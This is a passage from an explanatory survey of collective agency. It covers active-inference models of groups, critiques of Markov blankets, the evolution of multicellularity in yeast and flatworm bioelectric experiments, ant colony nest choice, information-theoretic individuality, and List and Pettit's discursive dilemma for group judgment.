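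The result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that any two agents trust each other equally, which would rule out most pairs of teacher and pupil. The second is that each agent believes one common cause lies behind all its neighbours. If it assumed a separate cause for each neighbour, the formula would change and the match with the spin glass would no longer be guaranteed.

Even when all the assumptions hold, Heins and colleagues don't regard the network as an active-inference agent, because it infers without acting. They point out that this conflicts with the claim that such systems consist of active-inference agents at every level. They leave open whether a network that breaks the assumptions could still perform some kind of group-level inference.

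### Two agents looking for food

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, asked which abilities of individual members help the group. They placed two agents on a ring of 60 cells, each with a private target and one target they shared. The agents had to work out where they were from a one-bit chemical signal. One agent had a good sensor, while the other's was almost useless.

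The researchers ran four versions of the model, 180 times each. Without any social abilities, the weak agent was slow and uncertain, and both agents went to shared and private targets about equally often. With a *theory of mind*, the weak agent used its partner's movements, and what it knew of its partner's goals, to work out its own position. It found a target faster, but the group did no better. *Goal alignment* made both agents ignore their private targets. This improved the group's result, although the weak agent was slower than with theory of mind alone. With both abilities, the weak agent and the group both did well.

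So better members don't necessarily make a better group. More theory of mind doesn't always help either, because an agent that relies too heavily on its partner can follow a partner who is confident but wrong.

The study gives less evidence on whether the group is an agent. Kaufmann and colleagues measured the group's free energy over many copies of the pair, as the distance between where the agents ended up and where the group "expected" them to be. The researchers chose that expectation themselves, and they had the group expect agents to gather around the shared target. If the group expected 99% of agents at the shared target and 1% at private targets, its free energy would be 1.61 when half the agents went to each and 0.01 when all of them went to the shared target. If it expected an even split, the same two outcomes would score 0 and 0.69, reversing their ranking.

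The group also had no sensory or active states, so it had no environment to sense or act on. Kaufmann and colleagues treat a complete run of the simulation as a single step of inference by the group. They suggest a larger model in which the group would act after each run and selection or learning would set the members' abilities. In the model they ran, they set the degree of goal alignment by hand.

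### Fitting one agent to a whole group

In *As One and Many* (2025), Peter Waade and colleagues simulated a group of active-inference agents, with a Markov blanket around the group, doing a simple gambling task. They then treated the group as a single experimental subject, using what it sensed and did to estimate the generative model of one agent that would behave the same way. Even in this simple setting, the parameters estimated for the group had no straightforward relation to those of its members.

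A small example shows why this can happen. Three members choose independently between two options, and the group follows the majority. If each member picks the better option with log odds of 1, each is right 73% of the time. The group is right 82% of the time, with log odds of 1.53. If the members' log odds rise to 2, each is right 88% of the time, while the group is right 96% of the time and its log odds are 3.20. A single agent fitted to the group's choices would look more decisive than any of the members, by a factor that depends on how decisive the members are.

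Unlike the spin-glass derivation, this method can be applied to groups whose inner workings are too complicated to analyse. But a good fit shows only that one agent *could* have produced the behaviour. A model of three separate voters fits these choices just as well, so a fitted group model has to pass a further test, such as predicting how the group will behave on a new task.

### A school that senses what no fish can

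Golden shiners are small fish that prefer dim water. Andrew Berdahl and colleagues reported in 2013 that schools of them can follow a moving patch of shade even though the individual fish can't tell which way the water gets darker. In their model, each fish simply swims more slowly in darker water, stays close to its neighbours and lines up with them. Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, asked whether one can describe a simulated school of this kind as inferring the direction of the shade.

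The darkness gradient can be estimated from differences in the fish's speeds. Suppose a fish's speed falls by 2 units for every unit of darkness. If a fish one metre further east swims 0.4 units slower than its neighbour, darkness increases by about 0.2 units per metre towards the east. Two fish give the gradient only along the line between them, so finding its full direction requires a third fish off that line.

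Heins combined many such comparisons in a probability model. The model covers the school with four overlapping circular patches and calculates a probability distribution over the gradient in each one. It then combines the four estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. He applied the model to simulated schools, doubling in size from 4 to 256 fish, and compared its estimates with the true gradient.

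He measured directional accuracy by the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. For the whole school, the average was 0.97 with 64 fish (equivalent to an angle of about 14°) and 0.54 with 256 (about 57°). The shade lies in different directions from different parts of a large school, so a single estimate can't be right for all of them. Within the patches, the average stayed between 0.76 and 0.96 for all group sizes.

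The model's uncertainty estimates were less accurate than its direction estimates. Heins divided the squared error of each patch estimate by the model's estimated variance, a ratio that should average 1. It rose above 1 at 32 fish and reached 2.98 at 128, so the errors were much larger than the model predicted. In a wider set of simulations, the ratio peaked between 96 and 192 fish and was lower at 256, though still above 1.

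The pooled estimate for the whole school was even more overconfident. In one analysis of 64 fish, a region that should have contained the true gradient 95% of the time contained it only 47% of the time. The model counts some fish more than once because the patches overlap, but assigning each fish to a single patch raised the figure only to 53%.

As a control, Heins swapped the speeds of nearby fish before giving the data to the model. With 64 fish, the cosine for the school fell from 0.97 to about 0.01, so the estimate depends on which fish swims at which speed, not just on the school's shape or average speed. Because the fish had already swum their paths, the swap changed only the data. It shows that the speeds contain the information, but not that the school uses it to steer.

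The link to steering is weaker. Heins predicted each school's next movement by combining the estimated gradient with the school's tendency to keep going the same way. The predictions were less accurate for larger schools. Larger schools spent more time in the dark, and a line fitted to the accuracy of the predicted headings explained about 90% of the variation between group sizes. But there were only seven group sizes, and Heins had used the same data to choose among 20 versions of the model.

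He also describes the test that would settle whether the school really performs the inference. It requires a physical quantity in the school that carries the supposed belief. We would read off the belief, let the school swim for a moment, and read it off again. If the school performs the inference, the second reading should match the first one updated by the rules of inference. Nobody has done this yet. One obstacle is that the model carries information over from moment to moment, and nobody knows where in the school such a memory would be.

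### Must the members be agents?

We can ask whether the members of a group perform inference, and separately whether the group does. The studies combine the answers in different ways:

| Study | Do the members infer? | Does the group infer? | Does the group act on its inferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries | Yes | If the three conditions hold | If the three conditions hold |
| Heins and colleagues | Yes | Yes, under strict assumptions | No |
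| Kaufmann and colleagues | Yes | By a measure that the researchers chose | No |
| Waade and colleagues | Yes | A fitted model describes it as doing so | A fitted model describes it as doing so |
| Heins | No | Possibly | Possibly |

A group doesn't become an agent just because its members perform inference, as the spin-glass network shows. In theory, its members don't need to perform inference for the group to be one. De Vries requires a single agent to have noisy dynamics, a steady state and a blanket, and his three conditions serve to give the group those same features. The definition doesn't specify what is inside the blanket, so a group of simple fish could qualify even if a group of sophisticated agents did not.

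An observer may be able to extract information from a group that the group itself doesn't use. Ramstead and colleagues simulated groups of agents that shared a generative model, and showed that the group's activity contained recoverable information about a pattern of stimuli. Tree rings also contain recoverable information about past summers, but they don't infer anything. For a group to count as an agent, its actions must depend on the information in the way that the inference requires, and it remains uncertain whether this is true of the fish.

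### Is the blanket a real boundary?

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as a tool for probability models. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish these "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the actual boundaries of living things. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't show that Friston blankets exist. The blanket changes when we add variables to a model or leave some out, even though the animal being modelled stays the same. The objection is especially serious for groups, which usually have no skin or membrane to guide the choice of variables.

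One reply to this objection is to make a weaker claim. Ramstead and colleagues write that living creatures behave *as if* they held beliefs, and describe the hidden causes in a generative model as explanatory fictions. De Vries likewise says that the dynamics don't require us to interpret internal states as beliefs. This answers the objection, but it means giving up hope of using the theory to discover which groups really are agents. The reply works better for robots, because an engineer decides which parts are connected and can then use the blanket to describe the wiring.

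Other critics found gaps in the mathematics. In 2021, Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed that the absence of direct influence between inside and outside doesn't guarantee a Markov blanket. The football robots illustrate this if we give them a memory. Suppose the ball has a 90% chance of staying on the same side from one moment to the next, the camera is still right 90% of the time, and the teammate's belief is always the *previous* camera reading. If the camera now shows left, the probability that the ball is on the left is 90%. That probability rises to 98% if we learn that the teammate believes "left", and falls to 66% if the teammate believes "right". The ball affects the teammate only through the camera, but the ball's position and the teammate's belief still aren't independent given the current camera reading.

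*How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (2022), by Miguel Aguilera and colleagues, examines some of the simplest systems to which the theory should apply, in which all influences are linear. The required blanket and the restrictions on circulating motion held only in a narrow range of cases, which needed a symmetry between perception and action that is very unusual in living things. The paper also questions a central step in the derivation, which treats the change in a system's average state as if it were the average of its changes. The two generally differ because a system's past interactions affect what it does next.

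Defenders have conceded part of this. Karl Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied to Biehl and colleagues that the criticism concerned an early formulation, and discussed which kinds of coupling are compatible with a blanket. Conor Heins and Da Costa accepted that sparse connections don't guarantee a blanket, and derived the conditions under which they do for a Gaussian steady state. De Vries mentions a newer derivation by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead that doesn't need Friston's physical assumptions but still assumes the blanket. The condition on coupling in de Vries's construction is therefore too weak. Anyone who applies it to a group has to check that the inside and outside are independent given the blanket, and can't infer this from who is connected to whom.

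The theory may also be too general. Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Bruineberg showed in 2020 that active inference can describe even a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If a governor counts as an active-inference agent, calling a group one may mean little more than that the group persists and has a boundary.

A defender can answer that very general principles are common in physics. The principle of least action applies to both a thrown ball and a planet, and it is useful because physicists combine it with a specific model of each. On this view, the free energy principle is a framework, and we should test specific models of specific groups. Heins's fish model is specific enough to fail. He lists what would count against it: systematic errors in direction, uncertainty that doesn't track the errors, and wrong predictions of how the school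 responds to changes. The model is overconfident, so its uncertainty already counts against it. Heins chose its current form because simpler versions were also overconfident, and a model that can be revised after every failure is hard to refute. He proposes to fix the model and its parameters and then test them on new simulations.

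## How do cells become an organism, and is a colony an agent?

Animal bodies are the most familiar agents made of smaller living things. Their cells descend from single-celled organisms that fed and reproduced on their own, so at some point groups of cells became individuals. Ant colonies are a harder case because their members still move about separately. Experiments on both suggest that becoming an individual is different from becoming an agent.

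### The major transitions

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995) describes how genes joined to form chromosomes, cells formed multicellular organisms, and solitary insects formed colonies. In each case, units that had reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. A liver cell, for example, can divide but can't found a new animal.

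Cells that form a larger organism often specialise. In the green alga *Volvox carteri*, about 2,000 small cells swim and never reproduce, while about 16 large ones reproduce and don't swim. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod describes this as a transfer of fitness from the cells to the group. Suppose a cell's fitness is its score for survival multiplied by its score for reproduction. A generalist that scores 0.4 on both has a fitness of 0.16, as does a group of them. A specialist that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other has a fitness of zero, but a group with equal numbers of the two specialists averages 0.5 on each score, so its fitness is 0.25. Selection among groups can therefore favour cells that have no fitness of their own.

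Such a group is vulnerable to cells that take the benefits without contributing. Suppose each cell grows at a rate of 1, plus 2 times the fraction of contributors in its group, minus 0.5 if it contributes. In groups that are half contributors, contributors grow at 1.5 and non-contributors at 2, so the contributors' share falls. If every group consists of a single type, contributors grow faster, at 2.5 compared with 1 for non-contributors.

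Most animals get close to the second arrangement by starting life as a single cell, the fertilised egg. Apart from new mutations, the cells of one body are genetically identical. Inherited differences are therefore mainly between bodies, so selection acts mainly on whole bodies.

### Six hundred days of yeast

In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) studied an early stage of such a transition in baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. They deleted one gene, *ACE2*, so that daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers and formed branching clusters called snowflakes. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that a growing cluster eventually breaks under its own internal strain. All cells in a broken-off branch descend from the one at its base, so clusters are usually genetically uniform, and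 their shape alone prevents most conflict between cells.

The researchers kept 15 populations, of which five could not use oxygen, five could use it but didn't have to, and five depended on it. Every day, they moved the clusters that sank fastest to fresh liquid to grow, which selected for size because larger clusters sink faster. After 600 rounds, or about 3,000 generations, all five populations that could not use oxygen had evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. Their average radius had grown from 16 to 434 micrometres, a 20,000-fold increase in volume, and their average cell count from about 100 to about 450,000. In the other ten populations, the radius less than doubled, probably because scarce oxygen reaches fewer of the cells in a large cluster.

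The cells had become longer and thinner, which at first reduced crowding inside the cluster. Later the branches became entangled, so the cluster held together even when bonds between cells broke. Clusters became more than 10,000 times tougher, although the individual cells were no stiffer than before. Deleting genes in the original strain to lengthen its cells and strengthen their bonds also produced large clusters.

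To test whether separate clusters had stuck together, the researchers grew red and green versions of one evolved strain in the same liquid. After five rounds, each of the 70 clusters they examined was a single colour.

Size and toughness are properties of the cluster that cannot be measured in a single cell, so Bozdag and colleagues conclude that selection was acting on groups. The evidence is strong, since the clusters reproduce, pass on their size and differ in fitness. In competition with the original strain, the evolved clusters rose from 52% to 99.9% of the population in three days.

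The experiment doesn't show why groups first form in nature. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* says that selecting for fast sinking isn't meant to imitate any particular natural pressure. Clusters can also spread for reasons unrelated to group living. In *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity*, snowflake yeast lacking a second gene, *CLN3*, outcompeted single cells that also lacked it, even without selection for sinking. The clustering may have been a side effect of changes in how cells divide.

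Large size is also an unreliable sign of a transition. According to *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, yeast cells that clump together reach visible size much more easily than snowflake yeast. Researchers increasingly think that a group's long-term adaptation depends on its growing from a single cell.

The evolved yeast clusters hardly qualify as agents. They have no specialised cells, and a cluster that sinks too slowly does nothing to sink faster. If the researchers had started to favour slow sinking, clusters in later generations would probably have been smaller, but no existing cluster would have shrunk in response. Under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the yeast adapts to changed consequences only together with the process of selection, just as a thermostat adapts only together with its designers.

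### Levin's account of larger goals

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) defines individuals by the goals they pursue and proposes comparing them by the scale of those goals. Scale here means the extent, in space and time, of the conditions an individual can sense and try to bring about. A single cell regulates its own chemistry from moment to moment. The cells of a salamander's stump together work on a larger scale, regrowing a leg over weeks and stopping when the leg as a whole has the right shape and size.

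On Levin's account, cells can pursue larger goals when they share signals. Every cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and many cells connect to their neighbours through *gap junctions*, channels that let ions and small molecules pass from one cell to the next. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* compares this connection to a partial fusion of the cells. A signal that arrives through a gap junction doesn't indicate which cell it came from, so a cell can't tell its neighbour's past from its own. A connected tissue can also sense and act over greater distances than one cell, and store more information. Levin (2023) calls these networks "cognitive glue" in *Bioelectric networks*.

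Cells can also stop acting as part of an organism. Levin interprets cancer as cells losing their electrical connection to the body and returning to the goals of single-celled life, survival and division. On this view, the rest of the body becomes their environment. If he is right, restoring the cells' electrical state should make some of them behave normally even if they keep their mutations.

Brook Chernet and Levin tested a version of this prediction in 2013. They gave frog embryos cancer-causing genes, which produced tumour-like growths whose cells had an abnormal voltage. When they also added ion channels that restored the voltage, fewer growths formed. They traced the effect to butyrate, a small molecule, moving into the cells, where it influences which genes are active. Voltage matters here, but one could explain the result without supposing that the cells had rejoined a larger self.

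An experiment on flatworms tests the idea of a tissue-level goal more directly. If we cut the head and tail off a planarian, the middle piece normally regrows both. Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues reported in 2017 that briefly disturbing the electrical signals between cells made some pieces grow a head at each end. The others grew back looking normal, but when the researchers cut them again in plain water, the same proportion as before grew two heads.

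The normal-looking worms matched untreated worms in tissue structure, stem-cell distribution and activity of the key genes that distinguish head from tail, which ruled out several ordinary explanations. They differed in the pattern of voltages across the body. When the researchers reversed the electrical change, pieces cut later regrew normally.

The voltage pattern affects what a worm will grow after its next injury, much as a thermostat's dial affects what the thermostat will do in the next cold spell. The comparison is imperfect because most of the altered worms still grew one head, whereas a thermostat set to 22°C doesn't produce 20°C on most days. Durant and colleagues also describe the voltage pattern as a switch with more than one stable state, which is a more modest description than calling it a goal.

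### When the whole resolves its parts' conflicts

Levin's account doesn't include a way to tell when the whole has agency beyond that of its parts. In *Biological Theory*, Richard Watson proposes measuring this agency by how well the system resolves *frustrations*, which are conflicts between the requirements of its parts' relationships. Resolving them well takes delayed gratification, because the system may have to accept more frustration for a while to end up with less.

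Four cells in two pairs illustrate the idea. Each cell is either on or off. A mismatch between two cells in the same pair adds 3 units of frustration, while a mismatch between cells in different pairs adds only 1. If both cells in the first pair are on and both in the second are off, the four mismatches between the pairs produce 4 units in total.

If one cell in the second pair switches on, it no longer matches its partner, so its frustration rises from 2 to 3 and the group's total rises from 4 to 5. If the partner then switches on too, the total falls to zero. But as long as each cell responds only to its own immediate frustration, neither switches and the total stays at 4.

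An engineer could force a cell to switch, but the competence would then belong to the engineer. Watson attributes competence to the system if the system acquired it through experience, by changes in the relationships among its parts. Suppose that past experience has strengthened each cell's response to each cell in the other pair from 1 to 1.6. For a cell in the second pair, the pull to switch is now 3.2 and the pull to stay is 3, so it switches, and its partner follows. Measured by the original costs, the group's total rises from 4 to 5 and then falls to zero. No cell planned this, and each still responds only to its neighbours.

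Watson's criterion excludes the two thermostats that work against each other in one room, because their conflict never resolves. It also excludes the snowflake yeast, at least on present evidence. The cells in a cluster are genetically uniform, so they have little conflict to resolve, and nobody has shown that a cluster learns. The criterion is hard to apply because we need to know what would frustrate each part and whether the system learned its solution or inherited it.

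### How ants and colonies choose a nest

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small cavities such as hollow acorns. When their nest breaks, scouts look for a new one, and a scout that accepts a site brings others to it. Ants gather sooner at better sites, and once enough are at one site, they carry the rest of the colony there. Researchers can therefore offer the same choice between sites to a colony or to a single ant.

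Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, tested colonies for a mistake common in people and other animals. Suppose nest A has the better entrance and nest B is darker, which the ants like. The researchers add a *decoy* that is as bright as A but has a worse entrance, so it is plainly worse than A but not plainly worse than B. Adding an option shouldn't increase the share of any existing one, a principle known as regularity. Yet in many animals a decoy does make A more popular, apparently because A looks good by comparison.

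In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) tested whether decoy nests affected how single ants and colonies chose between two nests, A and B. The decoys changed the preferences of single ants but not those of the 26 colonies. In 2012, Sasaki and Pratt found that single ants chose less well among eight nests than between two, while colonies chose equally well in both cases.

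The likely explanation, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, is that most ants in a colony visit only one nest and so have nothing to compare it with. Suppose a scout accepts A with 60% probability, B with 40% and the decoy with 10%, regardless of which other nests exist. If 120 scouts divide evenly between A and B, 36 accept A and 24 accept B. With the decoy present, 40 scouts visit each nest, and 24 accept A, 16 accept B and 4 accept the decoy, so the ratio of A to B is still 3 to 2. Recruitment then turns A's lead into a decision. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* notes that a simple model in which ants accept or reject each nest without comparing it with others reproduces the colonies' behaviour.

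Colonies don't always choose better than single ants. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that colonies did better when two nests were hard to tell apart, but not when the difference was obvious. Recruitment combines many weak impressions, but it can also amplify an early mistake that a single ant would have corrected by looking at the other nest. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, showed in a model that the best strength of recruitment depends on the number of options. A colony whose recruitment strength is fixed can therefore change its preferences when the number of options changes.

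The comparison with single ants also needs care, because a lone ant's errors may come from an ability that is useful in its normal life. A worker rarely has to choose a home alone, but *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* reports that workers can still compare nests directly, an ability that may help reunite a split colony.

In the decoy test, a fixed ranking of the nests describes the colony's choices, but no fixed ranking describes those of an individual ant. If an agent is something whose behaviour we can usefully predict from its preferences, then in this task the colony is a better example of an agent than its members. It also acts on its preference by moving to the nest it chose. The preference arises without any ant comparing the nests, but this doesn't count against the colony's agency, since starlings also seem to choose between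 food sources without a separate process of comparison.

### Carrying information into the future

Nest choice is one task, and a colony might be well coordinated in that task alone. A more general approach is to look for groupings that persist. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, define an individual as a grouping that carries information from its past into its future, whether or not it has a membrane or reproduces. If *S*ₙ is the state of the system at step *n* and *E*ₙ is the state of its environment, they define

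$$A^* = I(S_{n+1}; S_n), \qquad A = I(S_{n+1}; S_n \mid E_n), \qquad nC = I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n)$$

Here *I* is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Krakauer and colleagues call *A*\* organismal individuality, and it measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one. *A*, which they call colonial individuality, measures how much the system's state adds to the prediction if we already know the environment. *nC*, which they call environmental determination, measures how much the environment adds if we already know the system's state.

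The differences are easiest to see in a system with two equally likely states.

| What determines the next state | *A*\* | *A* | *nC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same, and the environment is an unrelated coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It stays the same, and always matches the environment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It copies the coin toss | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It switches if the coin shows heads and stays the same otherwise | 0 | 1 | 1 |

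An organism resembles a mixture of the first two rows. A squirrel's memory of where it buried its nuts is private information that it carries forward. Its thick winter coat reflects the climate, so the information in the coat is also present in the environment. In both cases, the squirrel's present state predicts much of its next one, and *A*\* is high.

A colony can be closer to the last row. The number of ants out foraging an hour from now may depend on the number out now *in combination* with the food they find. If many are out, finding food will bring out more, and finding none will send them home. We can then predict little from the present number alone, but much more once we know about the food, so *A* exceeds *A*\*. The ants can be individuals too, because individuality on this account comes in degrees and can exist at several levels at once.

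The right measure for colonies is less settled than this suggests. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, an earlier version of the paper, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) expected colonies to score high on *A*\* − *A*. In the last row of the table, that difference is −1, the lowest possible value for this system, while *A* is at its highest.

The measures also don't fix the individual's boundary, because neither *A*\* nor *A* ever falls when we enlarge the system. If we add a stone to the squirrel, and the stone never moves and is equally likely to be lying on either side, *A*\* rises by one bit. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter definition for simulated ecosystems, in which a set of species counts as an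 individual only if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts do and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse.

Observation alone can also fail to separate identical individuals. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, points out that we can't tell two exact copies apart by their contents. But disturbing one changes its own future and need not change the other's, so a disturbance can show that two yeast clusters with identical cells are separate individuals.

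Even with a good boundary, carrying information forward isn't the same as pursuing a goal. The stone does it perfectly.

### Does talk of goals add anything?

A critic can accept all these experiments and still reject the language of agency. Ion channels, gene activity and recruitment rules explain what the cells and ants do, so "the tissue wants to make a head" may seem only to redescribe the mechanism. The frog experiment supports this objection, since Chernet and Levin found a chemical explanation.

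Levin replies that thinking in terms of goals leads people to try interventions they otherwise wouldn't. We can change a room's temperature by setting the thermostat, without knowing how the furnace works. Similarly, a biologist who thinks a worm's tissue stores a target shape will try to find and rewrite that target instead of working out how to direct each cell. The flatworm experiment fits this pattern, because a brief electrical change altered the outcome of later injuries without changing the genes.

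This answers the objection that goal language is useless, but it doesn't show that the tissue has goals, because a false description can also suggest good experiments. A biologist who thought of the voltage pattern as a switch might have done the same experiment. The two descriptions lead to different predictions when the tissue meets a new obstacle. If the tissue has a target, it should reach the same shape by a different route, as Romeo does when he climbs the wall. A switch would start the usual sequence of growth whether or not that still produced the usual shape.

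## When does an organisation of people count as an agent?

The members of an organisation, unlike cells or ants, usually have opinions about what the whole should do. So the statement that a company wants to enter a market may only be a summary of what its directors want. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that statements about a group can't always be read this way, because a group that keeps its views consistent will sometimes adopt views that most of its members reject.

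### Three conditions for agency

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit apply the same conditions to groups as to any other agent. As List (2021) restates them in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an agent has:

- states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs
- states that motivate it, which serve as its desires or goals
- the capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

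An organisation's beliefs and goals can take any physical form, as long as they guide what it does. A bakery firm can keep its beliefs in a sales forecast and its goals in the minutes of a board meeting. If the manager signs a lease on a second shop because the forecast shows rising demand and the minutes record a plan to expand, the forecast has worked as a belief and the minutes as a goal. The documents would not count as a belief or a goal if everyone ignored them.

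The states must also be consistent over time. If a firm accepts in March that it can afford the lease and in April that it can't, it has no steady basis for action. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021) lists three standards that List and Pettit set: the group's attitudes must be consistent with each other, its beliefs must reliably follow the evidence, and its members must be able to act on its behalf.

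List gives a general reason to think that some groups meet these conditions. If we can't explain a group's behaviour without attributing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has them. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as maximising profit, and some theories of international relations treat states as rational players. The argument doesn't cover pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or workers on strike, who act together but, for List, are agents only as individuals. The argument depends on the claim that no explanation in terms of the group's members would do as well. List and Pettit's best-known support for that claim comes from a problem about voting.

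### Three judges and two premises

A court of three judges has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it, and not otherwise. The judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

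Each judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts are inconsistent because the judges vote 2 to 1 for each premise and 2 to 1 against the conclusion that follows from them. If each judge were equally likely to accept or reject each premise, independently of all other votes, this would happen about 9% of the time (in 6 of the 64 possible voting patterns).

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified the problem in courts. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call the general version the *discursive dilemma* and give a more extreme example. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so a majority of 2 to 1 accepts every premise, yet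 all three reject the sacrifice.

The dilemma can also build up over months. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence and in September to leave all other spending alone. Every member may believe that the budget must balance and so reject one of the three policies. But if a different third of the members opposes each policy, the party adopts all three.

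### The impossibility theorem

One might blame majority voting, but List and Pettit proved that a whole class of procedures has the same problem. Suppose a group of two or more must judge *P*, *Q*, "*P* and *Q*" and the negation of "*P* and *Q*". A procedure takes in everyone's judgments and returns the group's. They ask it to meet three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: it accepts any combination of individual judgments, so long as each member's own judgments are rational.
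- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members swap judgments with each other.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The group's judgments must also be *complete* (it accepts each proposition or its negation), *consistent* (it never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts), but no procedure can meet all the requirements at once.

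The case of the three judges shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both a contract and a breach" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach. This implies that there was a contract, which the court did not accept.

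For a larger odd number of judges, we can add pairs in which one judge accepts both premises and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so all three still have equal support. For an even number, a tie is enough, because if half the judges find the defendant liable and half don't, the court must accept both verdicts or neither.

### Ways out

A group can escape by giving up one of the requirements.

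| What the group gives up | Procedure | Result for the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Majority voting, but only when members' views line up in a suitable order | The procedure doesn't apply |
| Anonymity | One judge decides everything | Liable if judge 3 decides, otherwise not |
| Systematicity | Vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion | Liable |
| Completeness | Accept only what a large enough majority supports | No judgment on any question |

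The first route requires that the members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that this restriction avoids the paradox. If the number of members is odd, the middle member is always in the majority, so the group's views are the same as hers and equally consistent. The three judges cannot be ordered this way. Deliberation might align people's views, but Moen reports that List and Pettit see no good reason to rely on it, even in fairly conformist groups.

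Giving one member authority also guarantees consistency, but it makes no use of what the others know. A milder version lets a chair or a board step in only when the votes conflict.

The last route works because at least one member must accept every answer the group accepts, and that member is consistent, so the group's answers are too. If a group votes on three questions and accepts only answers with more than two-thirds support, fewer than a third of the members reject any one accepted answer. The members who reject at least one of the three therefore make up less than the whole group, which leaves somebody who accepts them all. In general, *k* questions require a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k*. With ten questions that means over 90%, and a group would seldom decide anything under such a rule.

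List and Pettit prefer to relax systematicity by letting some issues take priority over others. The premise-based procedure does this, but the group must agree on which issues are the premises. If our court voted on the contract and on liability, and deduced its view of the breach from those votes, the same judges with the same opinions would conclude there was no breach. Two groups can thus reach different views because their procedures differ, even if each member of one group has the same opinions as a counterpart in the other.

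### Does a consistent group need views of its own?

Pettit argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group with declared purposes will face the dilemma and must impose reason at the group level. If the employees vote on the premises, their company decides to make the sacrifice even though all of them reject it, so we can't explain the decision by the members' support for it. List and Pettit conclude that the company has attitudes of its own.

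The theorem alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A firm whose founder decides everything is consistent, and all its views are hers. A committee that requires near-unanimity holds few views, but some member shares all of them. Only a group that treats its members equally, accepts any combination of opinions and answers every question will have to adopt views that most of its members reject, and then only under certain patterns of votes.

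Even in those cases, the members' votes and the procedure determine what the group concludes. A clerk who knew the votes on the premises could work out the court's verdict without attributing a belief to the court. List accepts that the group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes. He denies only that the group's view on an issue is generally a function of the members' views *on that issue*. This is a weaker kind of independence than "a mind of its own" suggests. But a person's neurons also determine what she believes, and we don't usually infer that she has no beliefs.

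Moen's more practical objection is that people don't always vote honestly. Judge 1 thinks there was a contract but no breach, and wants the defendant to go free. If the court votes only on the premises, he can get his way by voting against the contract as well. The contract premise then loses by 2 to 1 and the defendant goes free, as most of the judges wanted. Moen argues that the procedure that was supposed to give the group its own attitudes has made no difference, and that we can understand the result only by looking at the individuals.

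The court's views still differ from its members' views, since it now officially denies that a contract existed, while two of its three judges believe one did. But judge 1's tactics explain this difference, and the majority's disagreement with the court is a poor sign in an agent whose beliefs are supposed to follow the evidence. Moen adds that no procedure can guarantee that voting honestly is in a member's interest.

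How serious this problem is depends on the members. Judge 1 has no reason to lie if he cares about giving the right reasons, or if he must publish an opinion that colleagues will check against his earlier ones. Even if members vote tactically, the group might settle into behaviour that is easy to predict by treating it as one agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) measure this for different voting rules in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Moen's argument shows that voting on premises doesn't reliably create a group agent, though one may still exist.

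### Four other accounts of acting together

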